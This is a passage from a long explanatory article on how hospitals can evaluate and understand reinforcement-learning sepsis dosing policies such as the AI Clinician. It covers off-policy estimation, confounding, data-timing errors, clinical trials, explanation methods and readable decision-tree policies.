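With so few patients, the basic formula can give absurd answers. With survival counted as 1 and death as 0, if exactly ten histories match and all ten patients lived, the estimated survival rate is 10 × 1,024 ÷ 10,000, or 102 per cent. On real sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues found that the variation in such estimates exceeded the whole range of possible values by many orders of magnitude.

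Researchers usually deal with this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias. If eight of the ten matching patients lived, the estimate is 80 per cent, but with only ten patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

The number to ask for is therefore the *effective sample size*, which measures how many patients really contribute to the estimate:

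ESS = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If ten patients have equal weights and everyone else has zero, the effective sample size is 10. In their guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues report that a sepsis policy tested on 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. They conclude that past records are most reliable for refining what doctors already do and least reliable for finding new treatments, the use that attracts the most attention.

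Sun and Tang report the effective sample size for every policy they tested. For one policy with four-hour steps, it was about 162, from a test set of roughly 2,750 intensive care stays. The policy's estimated survival rate was 94.9 per cent, with a plausible range from 92.5 to 96.7. The rate under the doctors' decisions was 94.1 per cent, which is within that range, so these data cannot show whether the policy is better or worse.

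To avoid weights of zero, they also evaluated a mixture instead of the policy itself. In the mixture, the policy's choice is followed nine times in ten and the doctors' usual practice once in ten. This represents partial adherence to the policy, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call such a mixture the effective policy, here with an adherence level θ of 0.9. An evaluator could choose another level. In the ten-step example, the effective sample is roughly 10,000 ÷ (1 + θ²)¹⁰, which gives the following values.

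| Adherence level | Effective sample |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 26 |
| 50% | 1,074 |

A hospital that expects its doctors to follow half the advice can ask the supplier for the estimate at 50 per cent. This estimate matches the hospital's situation more closely and draws on about a hundred times as much data as the estimate for doctors who follow every step. But the calculation assumes that doctors depart from the advice at random, which they don't. A good result at 50 per cent is also weak evidence of what would happen if they started to follow every step.

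Some studies simulate patients using learned transition probabilities instead of weights. Such estimates vary less, but they can be far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues rewarded survival with 100 points and death with −100, at a discount factor of 0.95 and an average of 13 steps. Since 0.95¹³ is about 0.51, a policy under which nobody died would score about 51 points. The doctors, with 21 per cent mortality, scored about 30. The learned policy scored 70 in the simulation, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

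An easy way to expose a weak evaluation method is to apply it to policies that nobody would use. Gottesman and colleagues applied one method to their learned policy, the doctors' practice, random treatment and no treatment at all. The estimates for all four had similar midpoints, and all but those for the doctors' practice were widely spread. The learned policy seemed to do best under a method that relied partly on a simulation, but it had no lead under one that did not. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, note that in other sepsis studies a "zero-drug" policy also scored well against current practice. If a supplier's method gives a high score to never treating septic shock, a high score for the supplier's product is not evidence that the product works.

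### Why patients did best when their doctors agreed with the policy

In the AI Clinician's study, deaths were fewest among patients whose doses happened to match the policy's. The OVISS study found a similar association for vasopressin. An *unmeasured confounder*, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the data, can produce the same pattern even when the policy is harmful, so the association alone doesn't establish benefit.

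In an invented example, 1,000 patients have recorded readings that put them all in the same state, for which the policy recommends a low dose. But 200 of them look much sicker than their readings indicate, with cold, mottled skin that nobody has entered in the record. Doctors give most of these 200 a high dose, which lowers their risk of death to 40 per cent, from 50 per cent on the low dose. Among the other 800, 10 per cent die whichever dose they get.

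| | Low dose (matches the policy) | High dose (does not match) |
|---|---|---|
| Look well | 72 of 720 die | 8 of 80 die |
| Look ill | 10 of 20 die | 72 of 180 die |
| Together | 82 of 740 die (11%) | 80 of 260 die (31%) |

Patients whose doctors agreed with the policy died about a third as often as other patients. Yet if every doctor had followed it, 180 patients would have died instead of 162, because the 200 who looked ill would have gone without the treatment that helped them.

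Importance weighting does not help here because it can only adjust for what is in the state, and these patients all have the same state. It would estimate that the policy cuts mortality from 16 to 11 per cent, when the policy actually raises it to 18. A larger database would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Nobody can tell from the records how often this happens in real data. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that learned policies rely on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", and gives a doctor's overall impression of the patient as an example of what records omit. Zhang and colleagues accept that this applies to their own steroid policy, which they describe as a source of hypotheses. Their learning method deals with sparse data by lowering the values it assigns to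 rarely tried treatments, but it can't correct for how doctors chose which patients to treat.

If doctors routinely act on information the software lacks, that information has shaped the records used to train the policy. The same facts that justify giving a doctor final authority are therefore a reason to doubt the evaluation.

### Errors in the timing of the data

Hospital records are irregular. A nurse may adjust a pump three times in an hour and then leave it alone all night. Most learning methods are designed for even time steps, so researchers cut each record into fixed windows and combine what happened within each one, as 43 of the 50 studies in the review by Frost and colleagues did. Sepsis researchers have customarily used four-hour windows since the AI Clinician.

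Two papers from 2026 examine how this step can mislead a learning program. *Off by a beat*, by Tang, Yao and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, deals with misaligned data in sepsis research. The data are misaligned when the readings that describe the patient come from the same time window as the treatment, so that some were taken after the treatment began and already show its effects. The software cannot have such readings at the bedside, because nobody has given the dose yet.

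In a hypothetical case, a patient's blood pressure falls at 09:30, a nurse raises the vasopressor dose at 09:45, and the pressure recovers by 10:15. The time windows run from 04:00 to 08:00 and from 08:00 to 12:00. The learning program could receive any of three versions of these events.

| Where the state comes from | What the data appear to show |
|---|---|
| The same window as the treatment (08:00–12:00) | The patient's average pressure was nearly normal when the dose went up |
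| The window before the treatment (04:00–08:00) | The dose went up in a stable patient, and a fall in pressure followed |
| The readings just before the dose changed | The pressure fell, the dose went up, and the pressure recovered |

The second row shows Tang, Yao and colleagues' remedy, which keeps the fixed windows but takes the state from the window before the treatment, so no later reading can leak in. Frost and colleagues agree that this removes the leak, but object that it often reverses cause and effect, because the fall that prompted the treatment now seems to result from it. They would keep the real times of decisions, as in the third row, and use a form of reinforcement learning that allows for unequal gaps between them. If the next decision comes Δt units of time later, the method multiplies the value of the next state by γ^Δt instead of γ.

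To measure the reversal, Frost and colleagues aligned the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions as *Off by a beat* recommends. They then looked for high or low blood sugar readings that led to a change of dose. More than 70 per cent of these pairs came out in the wrong order, and the share rose with the width of the window. This happened because staff typically responded to high sugar within 14 minutes, and two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window about 77 per cent of the time and in the same four-hour window about 94 per cent. Averaging also hid many of the dangerous readings.

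Their second experiment tested the consequences on a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. American regulators accept this simulator in place of some animal studies. A competent but imperfect program made dosing decisions at irregular intervals, from ten minutes to two hours. The researchers trained some new policies on the program's original records and others on the same records cut into windows, then let each policy treat simulated patients.

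The policies trained on four-hour windows performed up to 60 per cent worse than those trained on the unaltered records, and all of them did worse than the program they had learned from. The standard retrospective evaluation predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than these policies achieved, because it used the same distorted data. Its predictions were fairly accurate on the unaltered records.

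Shorter windows only partly solve the problem. When Frost and colleagues cut the records into ten-minute steps, treating a dose held for an hour as six separate decisions, most of the resulting policies still failed to improve on the original program. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on real sepsis records, using the shifted alignment. Policies with one- and two-hour steps were the most stable and did best overall in one of two training setups. But shorter steps give the policy more chances to disagree with the doctors, which reduces the effective sample. In that setup, the effective sample was about 160 with four-hour data and under 50 with one-hour data.

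Using real decision times seems the better remedy in principle, but they are harder to recover from hospital records than from the simulator, which logged every decision. A ward's records show when a dose changed, but they may not show when a doctor examined the patient and left the dose alone. Shifting the window doesn't require this information, so researchers can apply it to existing studies immediately. The evidence for using real decision times comes from simulated insulin dosing with decision times drawn at random, whereas real doctors come sooner when a patient is getting worse. Frost and colleagues also tested only methods that learn values directly, while the AI Clinician's developers first estimated how patients move between states.

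A hospital can protect itself without settling this dispute. It can refuse any policy whose state includes readings taken after the treatment started. It can also ask the supplier to rebuild a policy with a different time window. If the recommended doses change substantially, they depend on how the record was divided into windows.

### Reading the policy's predictions beside real patients' notes

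All these faults are hard to see in an average, and easier to see in one patient. *Trajectory inspection*, the method of Ji and colleagues, makes use of this. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, with 20,090 intensive care admissions, and worked through three steps:

1. **Choose suspicious cases.** They looked for states where the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave, and for patients who had died although the model predicted survival.
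2. **Simulate what the model expects.** From the patient's real state, they let the policy choose treatments and the model predict the results, five times over.
3. **Compare the predictions with the medical notes.** Where the two clashed, they went back to the whole dataset to find out why.

One patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her situation, doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a moderate vasopressor dose. Her notes recorded signs of fluid on the lungs, and the recommended treatment would probably have made this worse.

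The state occurred 632 times in the training data, and doctors had given the policy's treatment six times. All six patients survived, while 13 of the 161 who received the usual treatment died. The algorithm chose the policy's treatment because its observed survival rate was 100 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the usual treatment. But six survivors out of six is compatible with a true survival rate as low as 54 per cent. The developers had excluded treatments seen fewer than five times, and this one narrowly met that threshold.

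Other patients' cases raised the same problem. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had least often chosen the treatment the policy recommended. On average, the data for each state included 6.4 observations of the recommended treatment and 154.5 of the usual one. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of those states, but in 87 the policy recommended one. These states made up about a quarter of the training data.

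The other patient had collapsed with pneumonia and a large lung tumour, and later died. In all five simulations he was alive after 90 days, and in two he left intensive care within four hours. Fluids and vasopressors could not have cured his cancer, which the model's state did not include. The early departures occurred because the developers had cut every record off at 20 steps and attached the final outcome there. A patient who was still critically ill at that point but eventually recovered therefore appeared to go straight from critical illness to survival, and the model predicted the same sudden exit for patients at any stage.

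It also predicted that patients would leave intensive care while still on vasopressors, which doctors would not normally allow. Among patients who were discharged and survived, 52.8 per cent of the simulated ones had a vasopressor in their last recorded window, compared with 4.9 per cent of the real ones.

The method requires a model that can simulate patients. Because it deliberately picks extreme cases, it can't measure how often the policy is wrong, and finding no faults would not prove the policy safe. But it needs only a few cases and a doctor willing to read notes, and it found faults in a published policy that the average results had not revealed. A hospital could ask for twenty such cases from its own wards before signing a contract.

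### From silent running to a randomised trial

Past records can show that a policy is bad, but showing that it is good requires trying it on patients, usually with gradually increasing stakes.

The lowest rung is *silent running*, or shadow mode. The software calculates doses from current patients' data but does not show them to the staff treating those patients. Engineers can check that readings arrive on time, and other doctors can look for dangerous recommendations. Because the patients' treatment does not change, the hospital cannot tell from their outcomes whether the advice helps. But it can test the model's forecasts when a doctor's dose happens to match the policy's, by comparing the patient's state four hours later with the predicted one.

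The AI Clinician has reached this stage. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes XP1, a study in four intensive care units of two NHS trusts. The researchers wanted to check that the software runs reliably and to find out whether a policy learned from old American records was safe for current British patients. They showed the software's recommendations to off-duty doctors, in batches of patient data with the identities removed.

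At the next stage of testing, the treating doctor sees the advice. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to run the software in real time at the bedside in four London units, with a target of 64 participants. Senior doctors would say whether each dose seemed appropriate, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. The last question is useful because a doctor may not object to a dose she is free to ignore. The plan excludes patients admitted after planned surgery, who receive antibiotics as a precaution and can look septic in the data, and patients whose treatment doctors have already limited. Both exclusions address the kind of mismatch that trajectory inspection reveals.

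It is unclear whether XP2 ever started. Another copy of the registration, *AI Clinician XP2*, retrieved in June 2026, lists its status as unknown. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023, and the record was last updated that February. The copy on MedPath describes XP1 in the past tense, while ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists XP1 as still enrolling, so the registers are unreliable. XP2 was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial, but no such trial of the AI Clinician is known to have begun.

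OVISS is not on any rung yet, because it compared its rule with what doctors had already done. But the rule would be easier to test in a trial. It applies to patients already receiving norepinephrine and covers only when to add vasopressin. Because this is one yes-or-no choice instead of a choice among 25 combinations of doses, far more patient histories match the rule, and doctors in a trial could tell at once whether they had followed it.

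Only a randomised trial deals with the unmeasured confounder, because chance decides which patients' doctors receive the advice, so patients who look worse than their numbers end up in both groups. The researchers must compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, because comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with patients whose doctors refused it would bring the confounder back.

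Such a trial measures the effect of offering advice to doctors who may refuse it, which is what a hospital needs to know. Letting doctors refuse also means the trial needs more patients. Suppose 30 per cent of patients die under usual care and full use of the policy would cut this to 27 per cent. With the customary 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the trial needs about 3,550 patients in each group. If doctors follow half the advice and this halves the benefit, it needs about 14,400 in each group. When the steps of the policy depend on one another, following half of them may bring less than half the benefit, or even cause harm. The researchers should therefore record which consecutive steps each doctor followed, or they will not know whether a disappointing result came from the policy or from the way doctors combined it with their own practice.

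The result applies to the version they tested. If the developers retrain the policy, evidence about the old version carries over only where both versions give the same advice. A hospital can run the new version alongside the old one, count the patient states in which their doses differ, and have doctors examine those cases before anyone at the bedside sees the new doses.

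## Showing a person what a policy will do

A good trial can justify offering doctors a policy's recommended doses, but a doctor still has to decide about each patient. She needs some idea of what the policy will probably recommend next, which outcomes its reward function scores highly, and what change in the patient would alter its recommendation. A common kind of explanation in medical software lists only the readings that most influenced a single output, so it leaves all of this out.

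### One explanation, two different plans

At eight o'clock, the software recommends that the invented patient with pneumonia and septic shock receive 25 millilitres of fluid an hour and 0.14 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. Beside the doses, it lists the five variables on which she is closest to her group's average, which might be heart rate, lactate, urine output, age and temperature.

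Two versions of the policy could agree about this group but differ about the group the patient will most likely be in at noon. One version would then cut the vasopressor to the lowest band above zero, and the other would raise it to the highest, over 0.45. At eight o'clock, the doctor would see the same doses and the same five variables with either version. A large dose of vasopressor can reduce the blood supply to the patient's fingers, so a doctor worried about this would want to know what the policy will probably recommend at noon before starting.

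The five variables don't depend on the eight o'clock dose, because they concern only her place in the group. If someone shuffled all the doses in the policy, the screen would still list the same five.

### Whether explanations changed prescriptions

Nagendran and colleagues tested whether this kind of explanation affects what doctors prescribe. The 86 intensive care doctors in the study each chose hourly doses for 16 patients, the first four as practice. For each of the other 12, the doctor saw one of four things: the patient's data alone, the data with the range of doses other doctors gave similar patients, the data with the AI Clinician's doses, or the data with those doses and the five variables. Every doctor worked under all four conditions with different patients, so the researchers could compare prescriptions for the same patient across conditions.

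| Added information | Average change in fluid (mL per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are measured against what doctors prescribed when they saw only the patient's data. The AI's doses had a statistically clear effect, but adding the explanation had no further effect. Perhaps the doses alone had persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or the explanation was too basic. Several doctors said the listed variables did not seem medically plausible.

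Nobody knew the right dose for these patients, so the experiment measured influence on the doctors' prescriptions but could not show whether the prescriptions improved. If an explanation led doctors to accept more good doses and reject more bad ones, the average change in their prescriptions might stay the same. The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not prescribe closer to the AI's doses.

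For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The clinicians wanted explanations mainly for complex or unfamiliar cases and expected to need them less as they got to know a tool. They were not greatly concerned when two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was right. That attitude makes sense for alerts, because staff soon find out whether the patient got worse. It is riskier with a dosing policy, because nobody sees what another dose would have done, and a doctor can become familiar with the policy's advice without learning whether it is good.

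### Choosing which situations to show

Researchers have developed several ways to show more of a policy than its latest recommendation.

| Method | What it needs | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary | The policy, its values and a way to simulate it | A few short sequences of situations and actions |
| Contrast | Two possible actions and a model of what follows each | Two expected courses side by side |
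| Split reward | A separate estimate for each part of the reward or each future step | What the value of an action consists of |
| Readable policy | A limit on how complicated the policy may be | The rule itself, such as a short decision tree |

A *policy summary* is a small selection of situations and actions chosen to show how a policy behaves. The AI Clinician has 750 states, too many for a doctor to study, and in many of them the choice of dose may make little difference. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, built an algorithm that picks the states where the choice matters most. It defines the importance of a state s as

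I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

where both are taken over all the actions a available in s. If the best dose has a value of 60 and the worst 20, the importance is 40. If every dose has a value between 58 and 60, it is at most 2. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the policy in a simulator and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
2. Add the state to the summary if there is room, or if it is more important than the least important state already there, which it then replaces.
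3. Save the steps just before and after it, so that the viewer can see how the situation arose and what followed.
4. Wait a fixed number of steps before considering another state, so that the clips don't overlap.

Important situations often resemble one another, so Amir and Amir also wrote a version that favours variety. It compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces the old state only if the new one is more important.

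They tested the summaries on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with three computer players that had practised for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people recruited online watched summaries, each made of five short clips, of two players at a time. They then chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best player, apparently because it took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the version that favours variety raised the odds further, by a factor of about four, when the two players were close in skill.

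This is good evidence that a summary can help people choose between policies, but weaker evidence that they can predict what a policy will do next, because the experiments did not test that.

The importance formula also has a weakness that matters for drug doses. It compares the best action with the worst, even if nobody would choose the worst. Here are two invented patients.

| | Best dose | Best alternative a doctor would consider | Worst dose on the list | Importance |
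|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient X | 60 | 58 | −40 | 100 |
| Patient Y | 60 | 30 | 25 | 35 |

The algorithm would show the doctor patient X, whose high score comes entirely from a dose she would never give. She would learn more from patient Y, for whom a reasonable alternative is 30 points worse. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not suit problems with many possible actions. For sepsis, developers could calculate importance using only the doses that doctors commonly give to patients in that state.

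The formula also relies on the policy's own value estimates. When Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician, they found a recommendation based on data from six patients. A summary built on such estimates may present a statistical accident as a critical moment. Five clips also don't show how often each situation comes up.

A hospital replacing one version of a policy with another needs a different selection of examples. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that separate summaries of each policy may show situations where both act alike, and proposes selecting clips that help people tell the policies apart. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, Matsson (2025) proposes something similar, using a small set of typical past cases to show where a new policy differs from current practice.

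Viewers can also choose the clips themselves. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people request clips of a particular kind of behaviour. A doctor might ask to see patients whose blood pressure stayed low after an increase in vasopressor. People without training in logic learned to write such queries, though some struggled with the syntax. Queries let people find clips without the importance formula, but only if they already suspect what might go wrong.

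Language models can instead summarise a policy in words. In *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), 75.5 per cent of participants preferred written summaries to explanations based on demonstrations. But people who prefer written summaries may still misjudge what the policy will do.

### Comparing what would follow each dose

A summary describes the policy in general, but the doctor at eight o'clock has one patient and usually a dose of her own in mind. A *contrast* shows her the patient's expected course under the recommended dose beside the expected course under hers. For each dose, the software starts from the patient's present state, applies the dose, and uses its model to simulate the next few steps many times. The screen could show the likely blood pressure at noon under each dose, and how often the policy would later recommend a high dose of vasopressor. This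 would have distinguished the two versions of the policy in the invented case.

The comparison depends on what the simulation assumes about later treatment. If it assumes that the doctor will follow the policy throughout, it does not show how the patient would do if the doctor returned to her usual practice after the first dose. The doctor should therefore be able to change this assumption and see the result.

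Averages can also mislead her. If the expected pressure at noon is 68 mmHg under both doses, one dose may bring nearly everyone close to 68 while the other leaves half the patients at 56 and half at 80. A range or a few sample courses would show the difference. But no display can correct a faulty model, and one based on the AI Clinician's model would have shown the man with the lung tumour recovering.

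Developers can also search for contrasts automatically. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method that starts with a series of insulin doses and looks for a similar series with a better result. It can keep some decisions fixed, such as the dose when blood sugar falls below a set level. In simulations of diabetes treatment and a spacecraft landing, it found a better course in more than half of the test cases. The method is more useful to someone reviewing a policy than to a doctor treating a patient, because it identifies places where small changes in dose make a large difference. The simulations can't show whether clinicians would learn anything from the comparison.

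### Splitting the expected reward

The value of an action is a single number, and very different expectations can add up to the same total. One remedy is to split the value into components. The OVISS study of vasopressin, for example, subtracted 20 points for a death and added one point for each reduction in norepinephrine. Suppose that starting vasopressin now means a 30 per cent risk of death and five expected reductions, while waiting means a 25 per cent risk and two expected reductions. Without discounting, starting now has a value of −1 (−6 for the risk of death and +5 for the reductions), and waiting has a value of −3 (−5 and +2).

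| | From deaths | From dose reductions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | −6 | +5 | −1 |
| Wait | −5 | +2 | −3 |

The policy would recommend starting now even though more patients would die. A doctor could easily see this from the two components, but not from the totals alone.

The split requires a reward with more than one part, and the software has to estimate each part separately. It also doesn't show when the rewards will come. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* and split the value by time instead. In their example, a drone can fly down a path with four coins worth one point each, or up a path to a treasure chest worth four points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected rewards are as follows.

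| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The totals are close, but one path gives rewards steadily while the other gives none until the end. If the drone might have to turn back after three steps, the coins are clearly better. The researchers proved that the separate rewards always add up to the ordinary value. They also retrained game-playing programs to predict rewards step by step, with little loss of performance.

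Neither split would reveal much about the original AI Clinician, because its only reward comes at the end of each patient's series. The split by time would show only the software's prediction of when the series will end, so the doctor would still not know the noon dose. Splitting the reward helps her see what a recommendation is meant to achieve, but she needs a contrast or a summary to see the treatment.

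### Feeling informed and being right

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people identify a program's goal. The researchers trained four programs to play Ms. Pac-Man. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. One hundred people recruited online saw a moment from a game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the program had, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation.

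| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the player's training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% |
| Picture marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The two explanations that looked ahead did best. People who saw the marked picture, which most resembles the five variables on the sepsis screen, did no better than guessing, and their most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. The reward chart helped mainly with the player whose goal was to lose, because only that player's expected rewards were negative. Even with the video, only 11 of the 100 people got all four answers right.

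People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation, and of how easy it made the task, did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation only stated the next action, more confident answers were less often correct.

Other experiments also found that accuracy and confidence can change separately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) studied single predictions. People answered alone, then saw an AI prediction, and then an explanation of it. The prediction improved their accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without further improving accuracy. In the first HIGHLIGHTS experiment, people choosing between the 400-game and 2,000-game players did better with the selected clips than with random ones but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who watch a short summary don't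 know what it omits.

Another kind of test measures whether people can tell why an agent went wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 70 people tried to identify what in an agent's surroundings had caused it to fail. Of these, 37 were given explanations and 33 were not. A doctor asks a similar question when she wants to know which reading would have to change for the policy to recommend something else.

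Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should rely less on ratings and more on tests like these. They list several, including predicting the next action, naming the goal, and finding a change in the situation that would alter the action. Predicting the next action is the easiest to mark, but people may score well by guessing. The AI Clinician would have recommended no vasopressor about 70 per cent of the time in the American test records, so a doctor who always predicted "no vasopressor" would be right that often without understanding the policy.

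The wording of the question matters too. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked people to give an agent's next move "according to the explanation" in a simulated search and rescue. A correct answer shows that the person understood the explanation, but the agent may act differently if the explanation is inaccurate. The study also used decision trees that imitated the agents with 83 to 100 per cent accuracy. If its errors are independent, a tree with 83 per cent accuracy will predict six consecutive actions correctly only about one time in three.

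### Policies simple enough to read

Developers can avoid inaccurate explanations by building a policy that people can read directly. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, start from what doctors already do. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a decision tree that predicts doctors' choices from the patient's condition and recent treatment. Each end point of the tree groups patients whom doctors tend to treat alike.
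2. At each end point, recommend the most common treatment, or list the two or three most common for the doctor to choose from.
3. Estimate how patients would do under this policy, using importance weighting on records that played no part in building the tree.

In another version, the policy recommends whichever of the two or three most common treatments had the best average outcome. For sepsis, the researchers used records of 11,482 patients, with four-hour steps and the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations. Survival again counted as 100 points and death as −100. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times, dividing the data differently each time.

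| Policy | Average estimated value | Middle half of the 50 estimates | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 71.6 | 70.7–72.2 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8–82.9 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 73.7–76.6 | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 68.5–95.5 | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network | 89.3 | 70.9–98.9 | 2 |
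| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7–99.6 | 2 |

Random treatment has the highest estimate, equivalent to 99 per cent survival, so the high scores with tiny effective samples are meaningless. The most common treatment scores slightly above current practice, but its range includes current practice's score. The three-treatment list has better support, although unrecorded differences between patients could explain its small advantage. The results are clearer for rheumatoid arthritis, where the most common treatment has an effective sample of 406 and a range well above that of current practice.

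With a tree of this kind, the doctor can answer some of her questions about the policy without further software. She can follow the branches to see what the policy would recommend at noon if the blood pressure were lower, or which reading would have to change for the advice to change. But the tree doesn't show how the patient will respond, so she still needs a contrast to see which branch is likely. A tree can also grow too large to read, and Matsson and colleagues did not test whether clinicians could use theirs.

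Recommending common treatments also helps a doctor who will follow only some of the advice. If she stops following the policy and returns to usual practice, she will often give the same treatment anyway. Such a policy is therefore less likely to start a course of treatment that makes sense only if she completes it in an unusual way.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, used reinforcement learning only where doctors disagreed. From 15,653 intensive care stays, they picked out groups of similar patients with low blood pressure whom doctors had treated differently. This reduced 102,844 recorded moments to 19 *decision regions*. In each region the policy recommended no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both, and elsewhere it followed usual practice. All the recommendations fit into one chart. Other charts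 showed how each treatment was likely to change the patient's condition and which region the patient would probably enter next.

These charts showed some questionable advice. In the two regions with the lowest blood pressure, two of the researchers' three policies recommended no treatment. The researchers suspected that the algorithm estimated little benefit from treatment because so many of these patients had died whatever doctors did. In two other regions, the policies favoured both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses, which a doctor might hesitate to continue. The policy is clear partly because it leaves out detail, and it does not specify how much of either treatment to give.

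### What a readable policy may give up

The case for readable policies is that the doctor sees the rule that produces the dose, whereas an opaque policy gives her only a separate explanation, which may be wrong. Matsson and colleagues cite Rudin's 2019 argument for building readable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A readable rule also lets a hospital check for dangerous advice before any patient receives it, and could help a maker meet the FDA's test of independent review.

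The usual objection is that a simple policy may treat patients less well. A short tree has to group different patients together, and a neural network can respond to combinations of readings that the tree ignores. Matsson and colleagues accept that trees will sometimes fit the data poorly. In their sepsis data, the trees predicted doctors' choices almost as well as a neural network, scoring 86.8 against 88.1 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For rheumatoid arthritis, the trees did better, scoring 94.9 against 91.8. However, these scores measure how well each model imitates doctors, and a policy that imitates them closely could still be worse for patients than one that departs from their choices.

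The more serious loss comes from limiting the policy to common treatments. If most doctors give too much fluid, a policy that recommends the most common dose will repeat their mistake, and it can't recommend a better treatment that few of them have tried. Readability doesn't require this limit, since developers could write an unusual treatment into a short tree. But they would then find it as hard as the developers of opaque policies do to show from past records that the treatment works.

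For sepsis, nobody has shown that an opaque policy performs better than a readable one. The reinforcement learning policies that Matsson and colleagues tested had average effective sample sizes of between 2 and 19 patients, far too few to establish an advantage that would justify using a policy doctors can't read. A hospital choosing today should therefore take the readable policy. If a randomised trial later finds that an opaque policy saves more lives, the hospital would have good reason to switch, and its doctors would then need contrasts and summaries to see where each dose was leading.

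## How much understanding is enough, and how to test for it

If a trial found that an opaque dosing policy saved more lives, a doctor would have good reason to follow doses she could not explain. Philosophers disagree about whether that reason is enough. The answer affects what a hospital should teach doctors and test them on before giving them final authority over the doses.

### Proven reliability or reasons a doctor can assess

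Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use the example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff may trust a dose if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even though nobody can follow the calculation, a position they call *computational reliabilism*. Four kinds of evidence can support the claim that a program is reliable: checks against known answers and real data, tests of whether its results depend on a modelling shortcut, its past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

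Doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone could explain its effect, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that patients did as well with less drastic operations. On the view that accuracy matters more than explanation, choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it leads to more deaths, and some writers have called that choice a "lethal prejudice".

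In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to that charge by pointing out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one that they can't. The more accurate system won't save patients if doctors ignore it.

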